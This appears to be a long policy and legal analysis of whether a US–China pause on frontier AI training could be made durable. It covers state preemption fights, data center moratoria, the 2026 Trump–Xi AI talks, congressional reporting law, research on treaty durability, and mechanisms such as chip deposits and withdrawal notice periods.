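xAI has done worse elsewhere. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that in September a judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, mainly because the company had waited too long to sue. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had supported xAI in that case too. Another judge refused to suspend a California law that makes companies disclose what is in their training data, and xAI has appealed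 (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

A federal statute would settle most of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

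Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast describes it as barring new state obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that her position will matter more in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. Trump could still veto any bill they pass.

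A federal floor, which would let states set stricter limits, would suit an international pause. If the United States promised China that no American company would train above 10²⁴ operations, a state that set its own limit at 10²³ would not break that promise. The worst outcome for supporters of a pause would be a federal ban on state laws about AI development without a federal cap, because states could no longer limit training and Washington would not have done so.

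### Moratoria on data centers

States and cities have gone furthest in restricting data center construction. On July 14, 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centers, which stops state permits for up to a year. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives the cutoff as 50 megawatts and counts fourteen legislatures with bills to restrict construction. Maine's legislature had already passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

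Local voters have been more united. They favored tighter controls in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centers decided by November 4, 2026, according to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026). Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium a week after the elections. In December a stricter New York bill was on its way to Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

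These measures are good evidence that state and local politicians will turn away AI investment, but weaker evidence that they would support a pause in training. The politicians' main concerns are electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. The New York order exempts existing data centers and allows new ones below its 50-megawatt limit. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 50 megawatts could run roughly 35,000 H100s. By Scher and colleagues' figures, that many chips would reach the draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours.

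Companies can also build elsewhere. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) noted that New York had not attracted the biggest data centers in the first place.

Trump's December order is less restrictive of these rules than of other state AI laws. Under the order, his advisers may not propose overriding lawful state rules on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general reforms to permits. His administration has therefore left states with the power that could most directly slow the growth of computing.

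### States that oppose a pause

States could do the most to obstruct a pause that rested only on a president's word. Texas rejected Bush's memorandum in the Medellín case and later the Obama administration's request to reconsider the state's Iran sanctions. An unwilling state could reject such a pause too, and the president would have no law to enforce against it.

A clear federal statute would change that. The state could still withhold its police and inspectors, but federal agents could manage without them at the largest sites.

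Lawsuits would be the more serious threat, especially to a pause based on an old statute. States brought many of the cases that stopped President Biden from requiring vaccinations for federal contractors' employees. They could also establish standing to sue more easily than people who want a pause to continue. In 1992 the Supreme Court let Wyoming sue over an Oklahoma law that reduced Wyoming's coal tax revenue, and a state that lost tax revenue because a data center sat idle could claim a similar injury.

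### States that want limits when Washington does not

People who argue that states can keep an American commitment going usually cite the states' record on climate change. In June 2017, when Trump announced that he would withdraw the United States from the Paris Agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the U.S. Climate Alliance. About two dozen states, with more than half of the country's economy, have since joined and pledged to pursue the agreement's goals. Many kept their clean energy laws through both of Trump's withdrawals.

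That example transfers poorly to AI. Emissions cuts add up, so California's cuts help even if Texas makes none, but a cap on training works only if companies cannot avoid it. If 49 states banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a company could put its chips in the fiftieth and control them from anywhere.

A large state could respond by regulating sales. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers live in very small pens, although nearly all of those farms are in other states. California might ban the sale of models whose training exceeded a limit, wherever they were trained. The administration would argue that this regulates business beyond the state's borders, a complaint Trump already makes in his December order. A company could also avoid the ban by training larger models only for its own use, or by giving up customers in California, where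 about one in nine Americans live.

China would have little reason to pause in exchange for state limits, since Congress could override every one of them with a single law.

State limits would be more useful as a backup to a federal pause. If California and New York wrote the same cap into their own laws, it would remain in force there after a president withdrew from the agreement, unless Congress overrode it. Congress could also let state attorneys general enforce the federal cap, as it did with the 1998 law on children's online privacy. They could then enforce it even if a president told federal prosecutors to ignore it.

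Companies would probably object that only the president may direct the enforcement of federal law. The majority in *Printz* raised a similar concern about giving federal duties to local officials the president does not control. But Congress has let states enforce federal consumer laws in civil court for decades, so letting states seek fines and injunctions would be safer from this objection than letting them prosecute a federal crime.

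## The Trump-Xi AI talks and the president's view of limits

Any US agreement with China on AI has to start with the president, because China cannot bargain with fifty state legislatures. Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in the first eleven months of 2026, and the last two meetings produced statements about AI. The two leaders created a forum for talks, promised a channel for reporting incidents and, by one American official's account, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Nothing they announced limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

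### Washington, September 2026

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. China's list appeared the next day, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces it. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts' AI paragraphs, which nearly match. Each describes a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for incidents.

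The two governments' accounts differ slightly on timing, since the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026". They also name the technology differently. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's list calls it AI throughout and mentions no agreement on the name. A binding agreement would have to settle the terminology, because superintelligence in the draft halt agreement and the Sanders-Casar bill means a system far beyond human ability, while an "SI incident" in the White House's sense could involve an ordinary chatbot.

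The governments agreed to create the incident channel but did not announce when either side would use it. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union settled more details when they set up the Cold War hotline, to which some people have compared the channel. Their signed 1963 memorandum specified the cable routes and the equipment at each end. Either government could also refuse to answer a call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008.

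In the United States, an AI incident would most likely begin at a private company, and no general federal law requires the company to report it. California and New York have reporting laws, but those reports go to state officials. If a company kept quiet, the president could first learn from Beijing that an American model had attacked Chinese computers.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

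### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. This time the American and Chinese accounts of the meeting differed more.

Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) used the phrase "minimum guardrails" and added that Trump had discussed superintelligence with Xi without going into what it meant.

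Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim the next day, in a television interview described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording changed as he spoke. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could cover a missile defense system that fires faster than a person can react. The last only requires a person to start the operation, and both armed forces could probably promise that without changing much.

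Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It does not mention guardrails or an agreement on military AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account also says that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it describes no specific mechanism. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

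Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks the same day, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026), so the leaders had a chance to put something about military AI in writing too. The lack of a text suggests either that one side did not want one or that officials had not settled the wording.

| Outcome | American account | Chinese account | Legal form |
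|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Established, next exchange by November | Agreed, next exchange in November | Political commitment |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed to establish | Agreed to establish | Political commitment, which a binding technical agreement could follow |
| Military crisis memorandum (September) | Work to speed up | To conclude as soon as possible | Plan to negotiate |
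| Guardrails (November) | Trump said some were needed | Xi called for coordination on safety | No identifiable commitment |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Bessent described an agreement | No agreement mentioned | Oral political commitment at most |

Whether a promise binds a country in international law depends mainly on whether the governments meant it to. The September paragraphs have no signatures, exit clause or language of obligation, and China called its list "deliverables and understandings". An oral promise can also bind. In 1933 an international court held Norway to what its foreign minister had told a Danish diplomat about Greenland. But that minister had given a definite answer to a specific request, whereas nobody outside the room in Shenzhen knows which of Bessent's versions Xi accepted, if any.

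Trump would therefore not need to withdraw from any of this. He could end the dialogue by not scheduling a meeting.

### What the president must tell Congress

Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972, after senators discovered that presidents had made secret military commitments in Asia and elsewhere. The act required the executive branch to send Congress the text of every binding international agreement other than a treaty. In 1978 Congress also required officials to put binding oral agreements in writing and report them.

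For fifty years the act did not cover political commitments, so a president could avoid it by making a promise nonbinding. Congress extended the act to some of these commitments in a defense law signed in December 2022, and the new rules took effect in September 2023. Each month, the State Department must now send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees the texts of binding agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments", and explain the legal authority for each. It must also publish most of them within about four months.

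A nonbinding instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either committee asks about it in writing. The minority party can therefore demand a text without the majority's help. But the act exempts nonbinding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies.

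The September dialogue and channel probably qualify. The White House advertised them as achievements of a state visit, so it could hardly argue that they were insignificant. The government might answer that the fact sheet is the only text, in which case Congress would learn nothing new. Any later document on how the channel works would be much more useful to Congress. The State Department should have to report it unless the military or the intelligence agencies run the channel under their own authority.

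The planned military memorandum would almost certainly fall within the exemption if it is nonbinding. The Shenzhen understanding would constrain American forces most, but Congress is least likely to see it, for two reasons. An "instrument" ordinarily means a document, and the administration may not have one. If it does, the exemption could still apply because the subject is military, although a lawyer could reply that the president made the promise himself and did not rely on the Pentagon's authority.

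Even a full report would only inform Congress. Unlike the 2015 law on Iran, the Case-Zablocki Act neither makes a president wait for a review nor gives Congress a vote.

### The executives' call and Trump's answers

On September 12, less than two weeks before Xi arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported his warnings that humans could lose control of AI systems and that people could use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He wanted international cooperation and wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, where they would report incidents and track safety practices. Anthropic would accept such evaluators whether or not its rivals did.

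Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that they shared his concerns. Altman also said OpenAI would not go public before 2027 because of safety concerns. He later slowed his company's development, writing that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei still worried that Chinese companies might pull ahead during a slowdown.

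These executives know what their unreleased models can do, but they also have an interest in a general slowdown, which would protect leading companies from rivals who are catching up. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, suggested another motive when he said the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He told the executives to "go ahead" and slow down, and to stop pretending that they needed permission.

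Sacks was right about one company acting alone, but antitrust law limits what rival companies can agree to, and no company can bind its Chinese competitors.

Trump answered from his golf resort in Ireland on September 13, telling reporters that the warnings were exaggerated and that "negative forces" were behind them. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", but conceded in passing that "we can put guardrails". The next morning he was more categorical, posting that the only control AI required was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country already had (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also mocked Amodei and claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies".

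Trump's claim about power is only partly true, since existing laws let a president restrict who uses a model far more easily than who trains one. His point about China is better, but it applies only if the United States slows down by itself. If both countries stopped and each could check on the other, the country ahead would stay ahead. Eisenhower's science advisers made that argument for a nuclear test ban in 1958. Trump believes the United States is ahead in AI, so he could make the same argument for a verified cap. He would have to be confident that Chinese engineers could not catch up through better algorithms, which are harder to inspect than chips.

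China did not welcome the executives' proposal either. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering" would disrupt global AI governance. Xi speaks about human control and shared rules more readily than Trump does, but in the September and November accounts he did not propose that anyone stop training larger models.

In Shenzhen two months later, Trump changed his tone depending on his audience. He told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI, but acknowledged that AI's harmful side needed careful management. In a Fox News interview the same day, he said that he and Xi both supported safety regulation and would work on reasonable rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). Asked about working with Democrats, he said he would not veto reasonable safeguards but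 objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value.

Most investors would see a training cap as such a measure. Trump had moved from denying that AI needed rules to accepting some, and he had reserved the right to decide which were reasonable.

### Biden's approach and what became of it

President Biden's main domestic measure was his executive order of October 30, 2023, which required reporting of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. In May 2025 his administration also dropped Biden's Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world.

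Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, traces these reversals to different ideas about competition with China. On his account, Biden thought the United States could lead a race with no visible finish line, so it made sense to deal with shared dangers along the way. Trump's advisers thought the race had an end and that the country should win it. Their July 2025 AI plan was subtitled "Winning the Race". They narrowed federal work on AI standards to cybersecurity and to whether models do what their makers intend, where they accepted that failures could be catastrophic.

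Biden's diplomacy on AI outlasted his regulation of it. He and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva the following May. In Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office, the two leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments published this only in their separate summaries of the meeting, so it was another political commitment, although Werbach describes it as a signed agreement.

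The Lima statement was still firmer than the Shenzhen one in an important respect, because both governments put it in writing. Congress included a similar principle in the annual defense act that December. Trump has not publicly disowned the statement, and by Bessent's account he extended it from nuclear weapons to all major military operations.

That extension is awkward for the Pentagon, given its dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons. A promise to Xi does not change what American law allows the Pentagon to do. But if the promise means what Bessent first said, Trump has given China an assurance that his officials refused to give an American supplier.

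### The officeholder or events?

AI policy can change because the president changes or because the technology does, and the two causes are easy to confuse. The clearest example of the first is Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. AI models had not become safer that day, so the repeal can only be due to the change of president. Trump's later decisions, made as the technology advanced, are a better guide to how events affect policy.

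| Change | Did the president change? | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|
| End of required reports on training, January 2025 | Yes | The new officeholder |
| Voluntary testing order and ban on two Anthropic models, June 2026 | No | Models that could find and exploit software flaws |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No | AI incidents, public alarm and a summit that needed results |
| Human control of weapons, 2024 to 2026 | Yes | Little change, since both presidents endorsed it |
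| Talk of reasonable rules, November 2026 | No | Probably the elections as well as the talks with Xi |

Events seem to have moved Trump partway back toward Biden's position. He repealed mandatory reporting on models in 2025, but by mid-2026 he was asking companies to let federal experts test their models before release. Werbach partly predicted this in November 2025, when he identified frontier safety as the one area where the United States and China could cooperate under either president.

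This comparison is limited because Trump's advisers and political needs changed while he was in office. Voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January, two weeks before he said he would not veto reasonable safeguards. He may have adjusted to the new majority rather than to new evidence about AI. No one knows how Biden or Kamala Harris would have responded to the models of 2026, either.

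Trump's chip policy has also shifted with events. For much of his second term, he was more willing than Biden to sell American AI hardware to China. On November 16, three days before he met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened controls on those sales and restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. A scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a Chinese national had just made the earlier policy harder to defend. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a license.

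Who is president seems to matter most for measures that burden American companies, such as the reporting rule. Presidents agree more easily on talks, hotlines and human control of nuclear weapons, which don't burden those companies. A pause would burden them more than anything Biden ordered, so it is among the policies a new president is most likely to reverse.

### The case for leaving limits to the president

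Trump's remark about a strong and smart president was partly a boast, but there is a serious argument behind it: AI changes in months, and a president can act faster than a treaty process. Updating the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals took twenty months, while Trump and Xi announced their incident channel thirteen days after Amodei's essay. Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials only the weekend before the summit.

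A president can also bargain in ways that Congress cannot. American negotiators can offer to ease chip controls, lower tariffs or approve particular licenses, and can withdraw the offer if China stalls. A statute that fixed all these terms would leave them with little to trade. Chip controls may be giving the president less leverage, however. Bessent reported that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, though he thought that industry was probably many years behind.

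Under the ratification premium theory, Republican senators could take Trump's support for a cap as a sign that China was likely to observe it.

Trump has so far given them too little evidence to infer anything. He rejected international regulation and supported rules with Xi on the same day, and he has not asked the Senate or the House to approve anything. Sarah Kreps, one of the political scientists who developed the theory, told ABC News that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also declared AI vital to their competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

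### The case against

A president can undo anything a predecessor did alone, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order within a day of taking office. A president can also reverse himself, as Trump did over the ban on Anthropic's models. Given that record, foreign governments and companies will discount any limit a president sets alone, which weakens the bargaining power that presidential discretion is supposed to provide.

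Bargaining across subjects is also risky. In Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi's remarks on AI come directly before a warning about Taiwan. A president free to trade one issue for another might give up an AI safeguard for soybean purchases, or make a concession on Taiwan that Congress would have refused and get only a weak safeguard in return. Without a written text, Congress might never learn of the trade.

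The deeper objection is that the decision depends on what one person believes. In September Trump dismissed the danger that a pause would address. He may be right, and elected leaders should not simply defer to executives with products to sell. But he had limited means of checking, because federal testing before release was voluntary. Sacks acknowledged this limit when he told Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab."

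Eisenhower had a similar problem with nuclear testing until he brought independent scientists into the White House. A strong president who relies only on AI companies and his own instincts is less able to judge a training run than Eisenhower was to judge a test ban once he had those scientists.

China also cannot rely on a president's intelligence as it could on an inspection or a statute. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing. That would settle what they meant, but the next president, who takes office in January 2029, would have no legal duty to honor it.

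## Whether American promises last, and what makes them last longer

Foreign governments may suspect that every American promise is as easy to drop as the Shenzhen understanding, since the United States holds a presidential election every four years. Political scientists have studied democracies' promises for decades and disagree about whether elections and legislatures make those promises stronger or weaker.

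### Why democracies might keep their word, or break it

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis in which each leader repeatedly chooses whether to attack, escalate or back down. In the model, a leader who backs down after taking a public stand suffers "audience costs", meaning punishment by people at home, and these costs grow as the confrontation continues. A bluffing leader has reason to keep them low, so a leader's willingness to risk them helps a rival judge what the other side really wants. Fearon expected democracies to signal more clearly because voters can remove a leader.

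Lisa Martin's 2000 book *Democratic Commitments* argues that involving legislatures makes international promises more credible. If a president needs votes in Congress to carry out a promise, foreign partners can see early which promises Congress will support. A president who goes around Congress can act faster, but the resulting promises are less credible. The 2015 Iran deal fits her argument closely.

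Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued the opposite in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). In a democracy, power passes between coalitions that want different things, so one may sign an alliance that another has to honor. Autocrats usually stay in power longer and answer to a smaller, more stable group of supporters. Gartzke and Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely than other countries to help an ally under attack.

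Most of the evidence comes from military alliances, because a war reveals whether an ally meant its promise. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds 2003) found that countries honored their commitments about 75 percent of the time. They often failed to do so when their power or policymaking process had changed since they signed. Where little had changed, autocracies broke their word more often than democracies, and major powers more often than minor ones. The United States is a democracy, which suggests it would be more reliable, but it is also a major power, which suggests it would be less so.

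Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested the turnover argument. They found that a new leader who drew support from different groups than the previous leader made an autocracy more likely to end an alliance, but had no clear effect in a democracy. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the argument to foreign policy in general, using leadership changes between 1918 and 2018. They think democratic procedures for choosing leaders and making policy give new leaders less reason and less opportunity to change course.

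Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, doubt that democracy itself makes countries more reliable allies. Many democracies are in regions, such as Western Europe, where countries have settled their territorial disputes, so their allies rarely call on them. Once Nieman and Gibler account for how dangerous a country's surroundings are, democracies are no more reliable than other governments. Both kinds of government break promises more often when keeping them is risky.

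An AI pause would be more like an alliance in a dangerous region than one in a peaceful region. An ally may never have to fight, but a pause would test the promise continuously because it would cost companies money every day.

American practice also lacks much of what the optimistic theories assume. Martin, Leeds and Mattes expect democracies to be steady because leaders need other people's consent to change policy, but presidents have usually been able to leave agreements without anyone's consent. Carter ended the defense treaty with Taiwan by giving notice, while the Taiwan Relations Act, which a president can't repeal alone, is still law 47 years later.

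### Do treaties outlast executive agreements?

If votes make a promise stronger, agreements that win two-thirds of the Senate's votes should last longest. Julian Nyarko, a law professor, tested this in 2019 using agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012. He tracked them in *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regularly updated list, and counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list.

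He used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. It estimates the chance *h* that an agreement still on the list will drop off in a given year. The chance of surviving *t* years is then

(1 − *h*₁) × (1 − *h*₂) × … × (1 − *h*ₜ)

Agreements still in force when the data end count as having lasted at least until then, so recent ones do not look short-lived. Small differences in the yearly chance of ending add up over time. For example, using invented figures, if treaties had a 1 percent chance of ending each year and executive agreements had a 3 percent chance, 74 percent of the treaties would survive for 30 years, but only 40 percent of the executive agreements would.

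In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko found that treaties were less likely than executive agreements to drop off the list of agreements in force in any given year, even after controlling for the president, the subject, the partner country and divided government. The finding contradicted scholars who had called executive agreements both easier to make and more reliable. In an earlier draft, Nyarko attributed the difference to the political effort of getting an agreement through the Senate, but the published version left the explanation open.

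It is hard to tell whether an agreement's form makes it last, because presidents choose the form. A president who expects an agreement to be popular for decades can send it to the Senate, while one who expects a fight will avoid the Senate. The first agreement would probably last longer even if both took the same form. Nyarko's controls cannot fully remove this problem, because no list records how strongly each party supported each agreement. *Samsons or Methuselahs?* (Swaine 2019) compares treaties to a $2,000 kitchen knife from a company that makes a similar one for $100. People who buy the expensive knife probably also take better care of it.

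Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, raised the different objection that many agreements end because the parties meant them to. The United States made four food agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, each with its own list of goods and amounts. Nyarko's method would count each as a failure when it expired, although cooperation continued throughout. In Koremenos's random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 involved the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have an end date.

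She also argues that an end date can make a promise more credible. Under the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, exporting countries accepted quotas. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. A permanent deal would probably have been impossible, but both sides could accept quotas for a few years and then renegotiate. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in 1962 to 30.8 percent in 1983 while cooperation continued. By contrast, the United States has joined several permanent human rights treaties that, in her view, required it to change very little.

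Nobody appears to have rerun Nyarko's analysis with intended duration included. His result is reasonable evidence that presidents use treaties for commitments they expect the country to keep. It is much weaker evidence that putting an unpopular pause into a treaty would make the pause last, especially since presidents have withdrawn from three major arms control treaties that the Senate approved.

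### Would American law bind only Americans?

Some opponents of AI arms control worry that the United States would keep its promise while China cheated. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants limits on AI because it plans to cheat. They say American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct in the Cold War. They add that because China is behind, slowing everyone down would help it even if it cheated only a little.

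*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar case using two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ weapons programs in history. The institute therefore favors talks and crisis channels but no binding limits.

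The biological weapons case is a strong warning about agreements without inspections, because that convention has none, but it is less relevant to a pause that puts inspectors in data centers. The institute says AI has no equivalent of a battleship's tonnage, but a cap on computation is an attempt to provide one, and chips are easier to count than a model's abilities are to measure. Dodge and Hochberg's article also says, in a part that a footnote attributes largely to Claude, that nobody can effectively inspect computing time or engineering talent. Yet the same part names chip-making tools and advanced packaging as choke points that could hold China back. If only a few companies control those steps, governments could also use these choke points to track where new chips go.

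That answers only part of the objection. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a government would have to open its known data centers to inspection and also prove it had no secret ones. A cap on computation also does not cover work on better algorithms, which a country could do in a building with no unusual amount of hardware.

The American record is a better answer to the claim that law would constrain only the United States. The chemical weapons act lets a president refuse inspections, and Bush left the missile defense treaty and Trump left the Iran deal without relying on a finding that the other side had broken its limits. American law would probably bind American companies while a pause lasted, but it has not stopped presidents from ending agreements. China could reasonably fear that it would dismantle data centers and the United States would then leave.

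Even while both countries were members, cheating would be easier to discover in the United States than in China. An American engineer who noticed a forbidden training run could tell a reporter, a senator or a court, while a Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk by reporting one. This gives China a reason to trust the United States, but it also means the United States would depend more on inspectors than China would.

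### Raising the price of leaving

Patell and Guest, researchers at two AI policy institutes, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their analysis of promises also applies to a pause, though they do not propose one. They identify two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a country with a decisive advantage might no longer care about penalties that deter it today. The second, the type shift problem, is that the decision-makers or their aims can change after the promise.

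A working pause would reduce the first problem by keeping either country from getting that far ahead. The second problem is that a newly elected president might want to leave the pause. Patell and Guest sort costly promises into four kinds, and only some of them would affect such a president.

| Kind of cost | When the country pays | Example in an AI pause | Effect on a new president who wants to leave |
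|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that damages its reputation if broken | Small if voters elected the president to break it |
| Sunk cost | At the start, whatever it does later | Building an inspection center | None, because the money is gone |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | A fixed contract to maintain that center | None, because leaving saves nothing |
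| Reducible cost | At the start, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | AI chips held abroad, which it loses if it leaves | Large if the chips are valuable enough |

Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, particularly if breaking it seemed to help the United States. Even in ordinary crises since 1945, there are few clear cases of audience costs, where the public punishes a leader for going back on their word, partly because voters care more about the policy itself than about consistency. Voters might punish a president who had campaigned against a pause more for keeping it than for breaking it.

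**Chips abroad.** Patell and Guest suggest putting American AI chips in a country the United States does not control. American companies would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A hundred thousand H100s cost about $3 billion, less than 1 percent of the $500 billion that the backers of Stargate, an American data center project, said in 2025 they would spend. The size of the deposit is hard to set because one large enough to change a president's mind might be too large for Congress to approve. The United States might also be powerful enough to take the chips back by force.

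Finke describes a more direct control, in which governments hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop development by withholding its key. He does not assume such keys will exist, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that related hardware controls could take "several years" to develop. Many senators would refuse to give China an off switch for American data centers, but they might accept a lock that affected only the largest training runs and not hospitals, banks or ordinary users.

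Reciprocal inspections and staged benefits are more familiar ways to keep the United States in an agreement. A president who withdrew would lose American inspectors' access to Chinese data centers, so the intelligence agencies might argue for staying. China could also release benefits gradually, for example by opening another group of sites each year. The schedule should not run out, because a country that has received everything it was promised loses nothing by leaving. Patell and Guest see the same flaw in any deposit with a fixed repayment date.

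**Notice periods.** A notice period delays the reward for leaving. Suppose a new president values resumed training at *b* per month, leaving takes *d* months, and the lost chips, benefits and reputation are worth *F*. Counting only one 48-month term, leaving is worthwhile if

*b* × (48 − *d*) > *F*

A president who gives notice on the first day of a four-year term has 44 months left to benefit if the notice period is four months, and 36 if it is twelve. The longer period therefore reduces the benefit by less than a fifth. It matters much more late in a term, because a president who gives a year's notice in month 40 will leave office before it expires unless re-elected.

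Finke recommends four months for a different reason. In his scenario, a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and has started building the data center, and the members need time to leave the agreement and stay ahead. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months, but a company has completed one frontier facility in about four, so he chooses four months. That is short by historical standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that other researchers examined.

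His reasoning is sound for that emergency, but a short notice period would also let a new president withdraw just as quickly in ordinary circumstances. An agreement could require four months' notice if inspectors confirm that an outsider is building such a site, and a year or more otherwise. Longer notice also gives negotiators time to persuade a country to stay. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and reversed its decision before the notice period ended, though it did leave ten years later.

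If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no such clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The United States never ratified that convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Omitting the clause would also weaken a president's domestic legal case for withdrawing, because the Restatement supports withdrawal by a president alone only when international law permits it. But governments might refuse to join an agreement they could not leave, or might stay in it and cheat.

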